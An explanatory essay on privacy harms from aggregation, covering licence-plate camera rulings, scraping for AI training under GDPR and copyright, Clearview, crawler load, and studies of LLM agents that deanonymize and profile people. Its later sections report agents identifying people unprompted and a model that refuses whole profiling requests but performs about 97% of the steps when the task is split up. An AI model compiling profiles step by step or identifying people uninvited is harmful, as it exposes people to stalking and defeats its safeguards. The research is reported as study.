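In *United States of America v. Lawrence Sturdivant*, the trial judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the case "a close and difficult constitutional question." He admitted the evidence, reasoning that a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in a plate number that anyone can read. This does not answer the database reading, because Sturdivant would object to a record of where the number had been, and nobody claims that the number itself is secret. His appeal is now before the Sixth Circuit. *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026) describes the brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed on his side in November with the American Civil Liberties Union.

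Other appeals are further along. The Fifth Circuit heard argument about the cameras in early October, according to Stanford Law School's lecture *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*. In the lecture, the Fourth Amendment scholar Orin Kerr predicts that judges will gradually come to treat use of the cameras as always a search or never one. Bilyk (2026), in *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*, reported that the federal appeals court in Chicago was due to consider Illinois's cameras in September. As of early December 2026, no federal appeals court appears to have ruled on the cameras since *Chatrie*, so for now whether their use counts as a search depends on the trial judge hearing the case.

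Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, counts more than 80 cities that have already cancelled their contracts for plate readers or declined to renew them, though he also mentions studies suggesting that the cameras reduce car theft. He reads the recent rulings as going against the cameras, but he was writing two weeks before Lewis's decision. He notes numerous reports of police officers using the systems to stalk women. Those reports are a good practical argument for the database reading. An officer who wants to know where his former girlfriend parks needs only one sighting, which on its own is just a photograph of a car in a street. He can find it because the system photographs everyone's car. If he needed a warrant, he would have to justify the lookup to a judge, and he has no legitimate reason for it.

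### Only the government

The Fourth Amendment binds governments and those who act for them. Gorsuch noted that a search is still the government's when officials enlist a private company to carry it out, as they did with Google. But Google did not violate the amendment by recording where 500 million people went, and the man who compiled Hendry's file could not have violated it. Whether the police may buy location data from a company instead of demanding it is a separate dispute.

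Flock also sells its cameras to neighbourhood groups. If the residents of Alder Street put one up, it would record Hendry's car leaving for the pharmacy every Saturday, and the residents could look through the pictures without a warrant. Hendry would have a Fourth Amendment argument only if the police obtained the pictures and the court agreed with Judge Hill, though her neighbours might be breaking some other law.

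## Training on the whole web

Companies that build language models collect nearly every kind of fact about anyone who has left a trace on a public page, whereas a licence-plate camera records one kind of fact about everyone who drives past it. The companies aren't looking for any of these people. Carol Hendry's forum posts are useful to a developer mainly as examples of how people write. If she has a complaint, it is against a company that may hold every page in her file without knowing she exists.

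### From web page to model

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, divides scraping for AI into four steps in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). A developer first decides what to collect. It can send its crawler, the program that fetches pages, to a fixed list of sites, or let the crawler follow every link it finds. The crawler then copies the pages into storage. Next, the developer cleans them by removing web code and duplicates. Finally, it discards low-quality pages and arranges the rest in a usable format.

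To train a model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and mixes passages from millions of sites. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next in the text slightly more likely. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If everything online about Hendry comes to 400 tokens, they make up less than one part in 37 billion of that total.

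Nobody puts Hendry's pages together at any step. The crawler stores pages by web address, so the race results sit with the running club's other pages and the posts by "slowsplits" sit with the forum. The software that removes duplicates compares passages regardless of who wrote them. Training may adjust the weights for the race results one week and for the forum posts the next, without connecting the two. The result is different for people whose names appear on a hundred thousand pages, because training strengthens the link between a name and the facts that keep appearing beside it. This is why a model can recite a president's life story, and in that sense training does compile profiles of famous people.

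The stored copy is more worrying than the training. The EDPB warns that mass collection could give a developer "very detailed information about data subjects", whether or not the developer wants it. An employee could search the files for Hendry's name, much as the police in *Chatrie* could have searched Google's database for anyone's movements. But Google's records were already sorted by user, while the employee would still have to connect "slowsplits" with the race results. He could also do this with an ordinary search engine, so the copy helps him mainly when a page has since disappeared. If Hendry deletes her posts tonight, a crawl from last year will still contain them.

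### A file, a passage and a pattern

Information about people can remain in three forms after this process. The stored file is the simplest, since the developer can find, search and delete it.

A model may also have memorised a passage, meaning that someone can get it to reproduce the text nearly word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues sampled a large amount of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked it against the web. They recovered hundreds of memorised passages, including one person's name, address, email and phone number, and some of the passages appeared in only one document. Repetition makes memorisation far more likely. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models produced a sequence that appeared ten times in the training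 data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. The risk behaves more like a threshold whole, in which the first few copies hardly matter and later ones matter a great deal, than like a simple sum, in which ten copies would carry ten times the risk of one. Removing duplicates therefore helps people like Hendry, though it can't guarantee that a model has memorised nothing about them.

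The third form is a general pattern. From thousands of forum posts, a model may learn that monthly injections, missed doses and a sudden loss of running speed tend to go with multiple sclerosis. That association would be almost the same if Hendry had never posted. But it could help someone who already knew about a man's injections and his running to guess his diagnosis, even if he had never written a word online. The EDPB lists among the risks of training that models could infer things about one person from data about others.

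Each post strengthens the pattern slightly, and no contributor could prevent it by staying silent. A medical student learns the same pattern from a textbook. Nobody learns anything about the man until somebody applies the pattern to facts about him, and any wrong is easier to identify in that step than in the training. A forum member might reasonably regret having helped to build a tool that exposes other patients, but that doesn't mean that she or the developer has wronged the man yet.

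Regulators have disagreed about whether a finished model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store none. *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) sets out this argument point by point. On this view, Hendry could ask the operator of a chatbot to correct what it produces about her, but would have no rights over the model itself. The EDPB took a different view that December in its Opinion 28/2024. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, the board held that regulators can't treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous, and should look at how likely it is that someone could extract the data. The board's approach is better, because what matters to the person described is whether the model can output the information. Nobody can read sentences in the weights,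 but the same is true of a compressed file, which still contains the text.

In November 2025, two courts ruling on copyright cases reached different conclusions about whether AI models contain copies of their training data. London's High Court held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of the pictures used in training, because the weights did not store the pictures. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of well-known song lyrics, because the models reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The courts were applying different laws to different models, so both may have been right.

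### Is scraping more than reading?

Solove and Hartzog (2025) make the fullest case for the people described in scraped data in *The Great Scrape*. They argue that scraping conflicts with nearly all the principles that most privacy laws share, such as collecting only what a stated purpose requires, telling people about it, and letting them see and delete their data. A right to delete does little when people don't know which companies hold copies. A website's promise to share its users' data only under contract also does little if any scraper can take the same data without one.

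They argue that people don't give up these protections by posting in public, because people rely on obscurity. Someone might take out the rubbish in pyjamas, for example, because hardly anyone will be passing. They cite the rap-sheet case, in which the Supreme Court protected this practical obscurity.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that scraping is "simply machine-automated web browsing", which records only what a human visitor could have copied by hand. Solove and Hartzog quote this objection and answer that the difference in scale is large enough to be "a difference in kind". Building a face-recognition database of entire populations by hand would be impractical, so it is a mistake to judge each scrape separately.

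This is a threshold argument about cost. As copying a page gets cheaper, each copy stays as harmless as before, but at some point it becomes possible to copy everyone's pages. That point is correct, and the foundation's comparison with browsing leaves it out. But the same fall in cost made search engines possible, so we can't tell a harmful scrape from a useful one by scale alone and have to look at what the scraper builds.

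Solove and Hartzog also want the law to treat the scraping of personal data as surveillance, which they define, following the sociologist David Lyon, as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details". Web-scale training is systematic and routine, but it is hard to see it as focused on personal details, since a crawler collects boiler manuals and personal pages alike. The definition fits companies that scrape social media profiles to identify people or make predictions about them, and the article moves rather quickly between these companies and those that train on the whole web.

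Defenders of scraping also have considerable legal support. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably did not breach the main US law against computer hacking, though LinkedIn later won on the separate ground that hiQ had broken its user agreement. Defenders can point to benefits too. Journalists and researchers use scraping to find out what platforms are doing, and a ban would protect the big platforms, which already have their own users' data, from smaller rivals.

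Solove and Hartzog accept these benefits and don't want a ban. They propose allowing mass scraping of personal data only when it serves the public interest and benefits society at least in proportion to how much it benefits the scraper. An advantage of this test is that it applies to the project as a whole. But they say "mere conveniences such as workplace efficiencies" shouldn't count, which would exclude much of what people use language models for. Somebody would also have to decide in advance whether a tool with thousands of uses was good for the public. The test would work better for a product with one main use.

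For people like Hendry, then, the potential harm from a training set is complementary, meaning that the pages are dangerous to her only in combination. Training does not combine them, but collecting them makes it easier for whoever holds the files to do so. That is a reason to secure the files, delete them when they are no longer needed and keep health forums out of them. It is a weaker reason to say that the developer has already done to her what the stranger did.

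### Thirty billion photographs

Clearview AI scraped more than three billion photographs from websites and social media and combined them in a searchable database, which had grown to about 30 billion by 2023. Its software turned each face into a faceprint, a set of numbers that stays similar across different pictures of the same person. A police officer could upload a photograph of a stranger and get back matching pictures with links to the pages they came from.

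Suppose one page shows an unnamed woman at a patients' picnic and another shows a named woman, Carol Hendry, at the finish of a 10K. Neither page alone reveals that Hendry attended the picnic, but her faceprint connects them even if they have no words in common. This is a pure example of the complementary case. Clearview built its database to make such connections, which is not the purpose of a language model's training set.

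Clearview argued that the photographs were public and that the First Amendment protects people who gather public information, analyse it and tell others what they found. It had a respectable precedent in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), where the Supreme Court held that creating and sharing information is speech. Clearview could also argue that it should be as free to tell users which pages contain a face as a search engine is to tell them which pages contain a name.

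The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in Illinois, where a 2008 law requires businesses to get written permission before collecting biometric data such as faceprints. In 2021 a state judge in Chicago refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that Clearview's work involved some expression but treated making faceprints as partly conduct, so the state needed a good reason for its rule but not an overwhelming one. The law still let Clearview collect photographs, look at them and write about them, and restricted only turning public pictures into a way to identify people.

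That was a sensible place to draw the line, but the parties settled in 2022, before a trial could test it. Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies access to its database and to let Illinois residents opt out of searches. Solove and Hartzog call these "weak concessions", because Clearview was mostly selling to the police anyway, and the law had entitled people to be asked first. In March 2025, a federal judge approved a stranger settlement in a separate national class action. It gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company's value, so they benefit if Clearview does well.

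A California court drew a similar distinction using different reasoning. In *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, it let a claim for misappropriation of likeness go ahead because Clearview had used people's faces as raw material for a commercial product. The court said the company would have been free to use the likenesses in commentary on social media.

In May 2025, an Alberta judge took the free-speech argument more seriously, and Clearview still lost. He held that the province's privacy law defined publicly available online material too narrowly, and so unjustifiably restricted ordinary search engines. But he upheld the regulator's finding that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for collecting the photographs. The best answer to the comparison with a search engine seems to be that a particular use of copies of the public web can be regulated even if copying it can generally be protected expression.

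European regulators hardly had to consider free speech. Solove and Hartzog recount that France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million, and that Austria ordered it to delete data but didn't fine it. Britain's regulator fined it £7.5 million, but a tribunal ruled that the company fell outside British law because it served only foreign police forces. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back. The fines protect people in practice only if regulators can collect them from a company with no offices in Europe.

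### What European law asks of a developer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who processes personal data to have one of six legal grounds, even if the data are public. Consent is impractical for developers who scrape the web, because they don't know whose pages they are copying. Most rely on "legitimate interests" instead. This ground requires a developer to pursue a lawful and clearly stated interest, to need the personal data for it, and to show that the rights and interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

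Solove and Hartzog doubted that scraping could pass the legitimate interest test, and cited Dutch guidance that profit alone is not a legitimate interest. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the Dutch view in October 2024, in a case about a tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. Opinion 28/2024, issued that December, accepted that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest, but only if the processing is "strictly necessary" and the developer respects the balance of rights, according to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*. The opinion also says regulators may impose fines or order erasure when a model was built on unlawfully processed data. But the violation should not affect later use of the model if it has become truly anonymous, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

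The draft guidelines of July 2026 give examples of how this applies to scraping. A developer of a text model will generally pass if it scrapes only freely accessible pages that people have clearly made public themselves, avoids material whose owners have objected, limits memorisation, lists its sources and helps people exercise their rights. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator fails if it takes no steps against misuse. Scraping is outside people's reasonable expectations if the platform forbids it and blocks crawlers, but a site's failure to block crawlers doesn't count as consent.

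Several parts of the draft treat aggregation as a problem in itself. The EDPB says that scraping more websites increases the interference with people's rights. When a developer claims that contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the board wants the developer to weigh the dataset as a whole rather than each piece of data separately. The board also worries that people will censor themselves if a model connected to web search could identify those who "intended to express themselves anonymously". Hendry would recognise that concern, though the danger comes more from the search tool than from the training.

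The GDPR's definition of personal data also accounts for aggregation, because it covers information that someone could link to an identifiable person using any means reasonably likely to be used. The posts by "slowsplits" may therefore be personal data, and even health data, only because the race results exist on another website. In September 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that the same pseudonymous record can be personal data for a holder who could identify the person but not for one who couldn't. A small company that holds only the forum might argue that it has no way of identifying "slowsplits", but that argument is hard to make for a company that has also copied the running club's website and the pharmacy reviews, and it gets weaker the more the company scrapes.

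Health data are an especially hard problem, because the GDPR prohibits processing them unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one. The EDPB borrows a partial solution from a 2019 judgment on search engines, which applied the prohibition only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer that collects such data incidentally may be able to rely on this if it filters out health forums beforehand, deletes what the filter misses and stops the model from revealing the rest. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the board for admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it, but complains that the requirements don't always reflect this. The complaint is fair, because no filter could tell that a post about a slow 10K would become health data once linked to a name.

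German judges have addressed the difference between pooling data and compiling profiles more directly. In summary proceedings in May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users, finding that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. The group had also invoked the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms to combine a user's personal data from different services without consent. The court held that putting posts from both services into one training set did not count as combining under the Act, because Meta was not linking the two services' data about any particular user. By that reasoning, pooling everyone's posts does not create a profile of anyone. This describes the training well, but it offers little reassurance about what someone might later do with the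 pooled posts.

EU lawmakers may soon settle whether AI developers can rely on legitimate interests as their legal ground. The European Commission proposed a new GDPR article, 88c, confirming that they can. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the Council, which represents the member states, opposed the article in April 2026. But on 21 October the member states agreed on a negotiating position that includes it, now numbered 88bis. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that they also chose to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data.

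The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls this a "digital expropriation" that would let companies do almost anything with personal data in the name of AI. Cornelißen, in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), reads it more calmly, as writing into law what developers already do on disputed legal grounds. The new article refers back to the existing rule on legitimate interests, which contains the balancing test, so noyb's reading is not the only possible one. Much would depend on whether regulators still applied that test seriously. None of this is law yet. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects the European Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, after which the two sides must negotiate. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) found in early October that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart.

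The Council's text keeps people's right to object. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, written about the earlier draft, points out that this right is largely theoretical once training is over, because nobody can easily extract one person's contribution from a model. An objection made before the crawl is more useful because it can keep a memorable passage out of the training data, but it can't change the general patterns the model learns, which would be the same without that person's data.

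### A flood of competing books

Authors may object less to what a model reveals about them than to losing their living to it. Under US law, a developer that copies books without permission can plead fair use, a defence that depends on four factors, including the effect on the market for the copied work. Traditionally this meant that the copy, or something close to it, took the original's customers. Under a broader theory, called market dilution, large numbers of machine-made works can damage the market for human ones even if no output copies any of them.

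Within two days in June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco took opposite views of the argument that AI training harms authors by enabling a flood of competing works. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the use of their books to train Llama. Judge Vince Chhabria found that they couldn't show that Llama reproduced any meaningful amount of their text. He thought they had a much stronger argument that Meta had copied their books to build a product that could generate endless competitors to them. He expected this to hurt unknown authors more than famous ones, and some kinds of writing more than others. But the authors had barely raised the point and offered no evidence of lost sales, so Meta won. Chhabria stressed that he was ruling only that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments", not that such training was lawful.

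Judge William Alsup had already rejected the theory in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright protects authors from copies of their books but not from competition. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a machine that lets one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

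Alsup is right that each machine-written romance, on its own, is lawful competition if it copies nobody's expression, but Chhabria is also right that quantity can change what competition does to a market. The harm is additive at first, as each new title takes a few sales from the others, but it may also have a threshold. A romance writer whose income falls by a tenth will probably carry on, but if it keeps falling, at some point she'll take another job and stop writing.

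The theory has a gap, however, because it involves two separate aggregations: the many books the model produces, which do the harm, and the many books it was trained on, whose copying the authors are suing over. Removing one novel from the training data would not measurably reduce the number of books the model produces. Like one of Parfit's torturers, Meta could make this argument to every author in turn.

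In effect, American copyright law already requires judges to consider a whole series of similar acts. In 1994 the Supreme Court said that judges should consider what would happen to the market if "conduct of the sort" the defendant engaged in became unrestricted and widespread. A developer therefore can't defend itself by showing that copying one book made no difference.

The dilution theory doesn't close the gap completely. A developer might train on old books whose copyright has expired, newer ones it has licensed and text generated by other models. If the resulting model could flood the market just as well, the unlicensed copying wouldn't be causing the flood, and copyright would be the wrong tool for stopping it. Authors would have to show that recent, unlicensed books make models noticeably better at producing rivals to them. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between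 cookery books and crime novels. The US Copyright Office sided with the dilution theory in a preliminary report in May 2025, while conceding that this was uncharted territory.

Neither ruling binds other judges. Anthropic's case ended in a settlement over pirated books, not dilution. Alsup had held that the company could train on books it had bought and scanned, but not that it could build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works.

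### Too many visitors

Serving one page to one crawler costs a website a tiny fraction of a penny. A site that serves millions of pages to crawlers may slow down or fail, because each request adds to the load and the site can handle only so much at once.

Courts dealt with this long before language models. In December 1999 eBay sued Bidder's Edge, a company that compared prices across auction sites and queried eBay's about 100,000 times a day. eBay estimated that these queries made up no more than 1.53% of the requests it received. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California still ordered the company to stop. He relied on trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with other people's movable property. The crawler did little harm by itself, but he worried that if he let it continue "unchecked", others would follow and eBay's system would suffer. He judged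 one company by what would happen if many did the same, as courts do under the 1994 test for fair use.

California's Supreme Court made such claims harder in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel engineer had sent six emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 employees. The messages caused no damage and didn't slow the computers, and Intel's real objection was to their content. The court held, by four votes to three, that the tort requires actual or threatened harm to the system or its use. The two decisions are compatible if the threat in the eBay case was realistic. That threat was a guess in 2000, when few companies had a reason to copy entire websites.

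The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for images, videos and other files had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs collecting material for AI. Bots made up about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. If the two percentages count the same kind of request, a bot's visit was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be among the most expensive. Human readers tend to request the same popular pages, which the foundation keeps ready on servers near them. Crawlers request everything, including obscure pages that only its central data centres can supply.

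The foundation also said that when Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan that its normal network traffic doubled and some of its connections filled for about an hour. It could ordinarily have absorbed such a surge, but crawlers had already used up much of the spare capacity.

Sometimes a single crawler causes all the harm. Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, costing the site more than $5,000. That crawler's operator is like the man who turns one dial through a thousand notches, and can't excuse the total by saying that each request was harmless. When fifty crawlers cause the harm together, the case looks more like Feinberg's polluters, and some system of quotas makes more sense than looking for a culprit.

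Quotas on crawling are fairly easy to design. A site can count requests, limit how many each visitor makes per minute, or charge heavy users for a separate feed, as Wikimedia does. The main difficulty is that some crawlers disguise themselves as ordinary browsers. Others ignore robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers should leave alone. Solove and Hartzog, quoting the journalist David Pierce, describe robots.txt as "a handshake deal" with no particular legal authority.

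Wikimedia also worries about losing readers, and in October 2025 it reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. People who get Wikipedia's content from a chatbot or a search summary don't visit the site, and some of them would have become volunteers or donors. The objection is that AI companies use what volunteers built without sustaining it, and it would be just as strong if Wikimedia's servers could easily handle the crawlers.

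### Complaints about a single page

A rough test of whether a complaint depends on aggregation is whether it would still apply if the developer had copied only one page. Complaints about overloaded websites and dilution would not, and neither would Hendry's fear of someone joining up her pages. These are therefore real aggregation arguments. The one about servers is the strongest, because the harm is measurable and the operator of a crawler can see its own share of it.

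Many of the other complaints hold even for a single item. Downloading one pirated novel is an infringement, which is why Anthropic's settlement could set a price per book. Collecting a single health record may be unlawful in Europe. A forum whose terms forbid scraping can object to the first request. Illinois law requires permission for each faceprint, so even Clearview's trouble there began with the first one. The scale of training multiplies these wrongs but doesn't create them, and people who object to them weaken their case by resting it on the theory that harmless parts add up to a harm.

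A complaint about fairness also remains, and it may bother people most. A few companies have made valuable products from what nearly everyone wrote, and have paid few of the writers. Aggregation explains why the contributors find it so hard to claim a share. In *Dwyer v. American Express*, which Solove and Hartzog discuss, cardholders objected to the sale of lists compiled from their spending, and the court answered that the company had created the value by putting the names together. Similarly, if developers paid out a billion dollars evenly across 15 trillion tokens, Hendry's 400 would earn her less than three cents. If anyone owes that money, it would make more sense to pay it to the public than to her.

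## AI agents that compile profiles

Someone who asks an AI agent about Carol Hendry has a reason to connect her pages with one another, unlike a company that trains a model on them. The agent may need only minutes to do what took the person who compiled her profile an afternoon. Since 2025, several research teams have measured how well such agents work, what they cost and how often they are wrong.

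An agent goes through roughly four stages, usually more than once. It collects text by or about a person, infers facts that the text doesn't state, searches for other pages that fit those facts, and compares the candidates it finds. From the posts by "slowsplits", an agent would conclude that the author was a runner with multiple sclerosis who had slowed by nine minutes. It would then find the race results and, by comparing the candidates, identify Hendry. The agent could then start again from her name.

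### Reading between the posts

This line of research began with inference in 2023, when Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer from Reddit posts about other things where users lived, what their jobs were and roughly how much they earned. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one of their examples, a writer complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre Melbourne is known for, and reveals her age by mentioning that she watched *Twin Peaks* after school.

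*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automatically reads a person's whole posting history. One copy of a model plans the work, a second fetches posts, a third extracts facts, and a fourth removes duplicates and contradictions. The researchers ran the system with GPT-4 on 250 active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced about 86 facts per user, including facts about health problems and family troubles.

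Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 facts. The system had rated 98% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, and the researchers agreed with all of those. But they could check only whether the posts supported each fact, because they didn't know who the users were. If a man claimed on Reddit to be younger than he is, the false age would pass this check.

Fewer than 5% of the users had revealed a direct identifier, and those who wrote most about sensitive matters tended to reveal less identifying information, so people were apparently taking some care. The researchers searched LinkedIn by hand for the ten most identifiable users and narrowed each one down to fewer than five candidates. In one case, location, occupation, education and gender matched only one person, whose profile also recorded a past family trauma.

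Du and colleagues tested the system against known answers using 220 Twitter accounts, with names, places and organisations masked. GPT-4 named the right person 92% of the time when given the system's profiles of public figures. This is weak evidence about Hendry, because GPT-4 already knew about these people and only had to recognise them. The results for PhD students are more relevant. Between 84% and 91% of the facts about them were right, depending on the model. A run with GPT-4 cost about $0.59 and took half a minute, while a person needed about an hour.

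### Putting a name to an account

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could also find a person's name. The study used 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model removed names, links and usernames, and an agent with web search then tried to identify the users. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost at most about $6.

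These accounts were anonymous only because the researchers had anonymized them. Someone who links to their LinkedIn profile isn't hiding their identity and will freely mention an employer or a conference talk. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such accounts are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. For ethical reasons, they didn't try to identify anyone behind a real pseudonym on Hacker News or Reddit.

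Their most realistic test used interviews with scientists about how they use AI. Anthropic had published these interviews with identifying details removed. Of the 33 scientists, the agent apparently named nine correctly and two wrongly, and it refused or abstained on the other 22. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves. That success rate, about a quarter, is far below 67%, but these scientists had been promised some protection.

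People who write more are much easier to identify. In another test, the team split Reddit film fans' comments between two sets of communities and tried to match the halves. They set the system so that nine in ten of its matches were right. It identified 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both halves, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Hendry has written little on her forum, which protects her somewhat, but "nine minutes over 10K" is a more distinctive clue than a favourite film.

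### Connections that nobody asked for

An agent may identify someone even when its user has no interest in who they are. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 60 pairs of tables, one anonymous and one not. Each table had ten records, and only one person appeared in both. They combined each pair with three requests, making 180 cases. In the innocent version of the request, the user asked a question such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more.

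Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 77% of the innocent cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked the models to find any person who appeared in both tables, the figures rose to 92%, 48% and 85%. Real data would be harder, because it may not contain exactly one match among ten rows. But the result raises a problem for the idea that a purpose is what links a series of steps, because the analyst here learned a name without intending to identify anyone.

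Ko and colleagues also used the search histories that AOL released in 2006. They selected 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or hobbies, and from these a web-searching agent produced ten identities that the team could confirm. From 30 privacy-relevant ChatGPT conversations, it identified only one user, a member of a group of at most twelve possible users. Chat logs are still a particular worry because the chatbot asks follow-up questions. Someone who mentions a sore knee may go on to explain which race they were running.

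Several agents can also leak a secret that none of them holds. For example, a caller could work out Hendry's hospital department if one agent told him the day of her appointment and another told him the time. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal studied such leaks in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025). Agents that only reasoned step by step before answering blocked about 39% of the sensitive combinations. Telling them to consider what the questioner might be piecing together raised this to as much as 97%, but they also refused more harmless questions. The best balance between blocking leaks and answering harmless questions came from letting the agents consult one another about what they had already disclosed, which is itself a form of aggregation.

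### A hundred facts for three dollars

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, worked in the opposite direction, from a name to everything else. They gave their agent the full name and employer of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found an average of 96 facts per person, of which 93% were right, for less than $3. Human investigators took 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all of them right. (The paper's summary promises a profile within ten minutes, but the Gemini runs averaged 21.)

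Academics leave unusually good records, so the team repeated the exercise with 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations, who checked their own profiles. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found about 68 details per volunteer, and 92% were correct. One volunteer had posted pictures from cafés near work on weekdays and from another city at weekends. The agent used these to work out the volunteer's commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. No single post contained any of this, and the volunteer was shocked to see it.

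The same team surveyed 60 people, who rated profiles combined from several sources as more invasive than inferences from a single source. But the respondents disagreed widely, much as philosophers do, about whether investigating someone's public information is an invasion at all.

### When everyone can afford it

A skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues as these agents. Lermen and colleagues, like Staab's team before them, think the main change is the cost. Practical obscurity depended on the effort required to compile a profile, but doing so now takes only a one-sentence prompt and a few dollars.

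This matters less for the most dangerous people than one might expect. A stalker would always have spent an afternoon, perhaps even a month, compiling a file on Hendry. The time it took deterred people who were only mildly interested, such as a landlord with twelve applicants, a parent annoyed about a grade, or a man she is meeting for coffee. Only the few people with a fairly strong motive, sometimes a terrible one, used to make the effort.

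When profiles are cheap, someone can also begin without a target. At $3 each, profiling all forty women in Hendry's race category would cost $120, and a seller of dubious cures could pick out the ones who are ill. The police in *Chatrie* similarly started with a place and looked for a suspect.

The price of identifying someone depends on how well the data is protected. The team that attacked Google's anonymised search histories spent many times as much on each confirmed match as it cost to identify a Hacker News user. Newer models have since replaced all those used in these experiments, so today's agents would probably do better wherever they didn't refuse.

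### The wrong runner

Dana Pruitt, another invented runner, also ran nine minutes slower than the spring before, because this time she ran with her daughter. She has never posted about her health. If an agent wrongly identifies her as "slowsplits", somebody will read that she has multiple sclerosis, and she can't correct the error because nobody will tell her about it.

A larger share of matches are false when few of the people under investigation can be found. Suppose an agent correctly names half of the people who can be found and gives a wrong name to 1% of those who can't. If 5,000 of 10,000 account holders can be found, the agent produces 2,500 right names and 50 wrong ones. If only 100 can be found, the same agent produces 50 right names and 99 wrong ones.

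Lermen and colleagues express this as a formula. Let π be the share of accounts that have a true match, T the share of those that the agent names correctly, M the share of those that it names wrongly, and F the share of all other accounts to which it gives any name. The share of names that are right is then

πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a cautious attacker could still find 9% of the matches, with 90% of the names correct. This is the least convincing claim in the paper. By their own formula, the attack could give only about one false name for every million accounts without a match, but they tested only about 5,000 such accounts. Even if the attack made no mistakes on those, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, and at that rate more than 98% of the names would be wrong.

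Profiles of the right person contain errors too. At 93% accuracy, about seven of 96 facts are false, and in Chen and colleagues' test of the computer scientists, GPT-4.1 produced about 21 false facts per person. The Gemini version scored 83% for valid photographs of the right person and the human investigators scored 40%, but the investigators got none of their facts wrong. Checking a profile still takes a person's time, so as profiles get cheaper, checking them will seem less worthwhile.

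### Judging a step, a file or a task

A company that wants its model to refuse improper profiling has to decide what the model should examine, because a model that examines each lookup separately will find almost nothing to refuse. Google's research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused all 30 of Chen and colleagues' requests for a profile. When their software gave the same model one small step at a time, the model refused about 3% of the steps. Adding an instruction to refuse privacy-invading tasks blocked no steps with three of the four models they tried, and 7% of one kind of step with the fourth.

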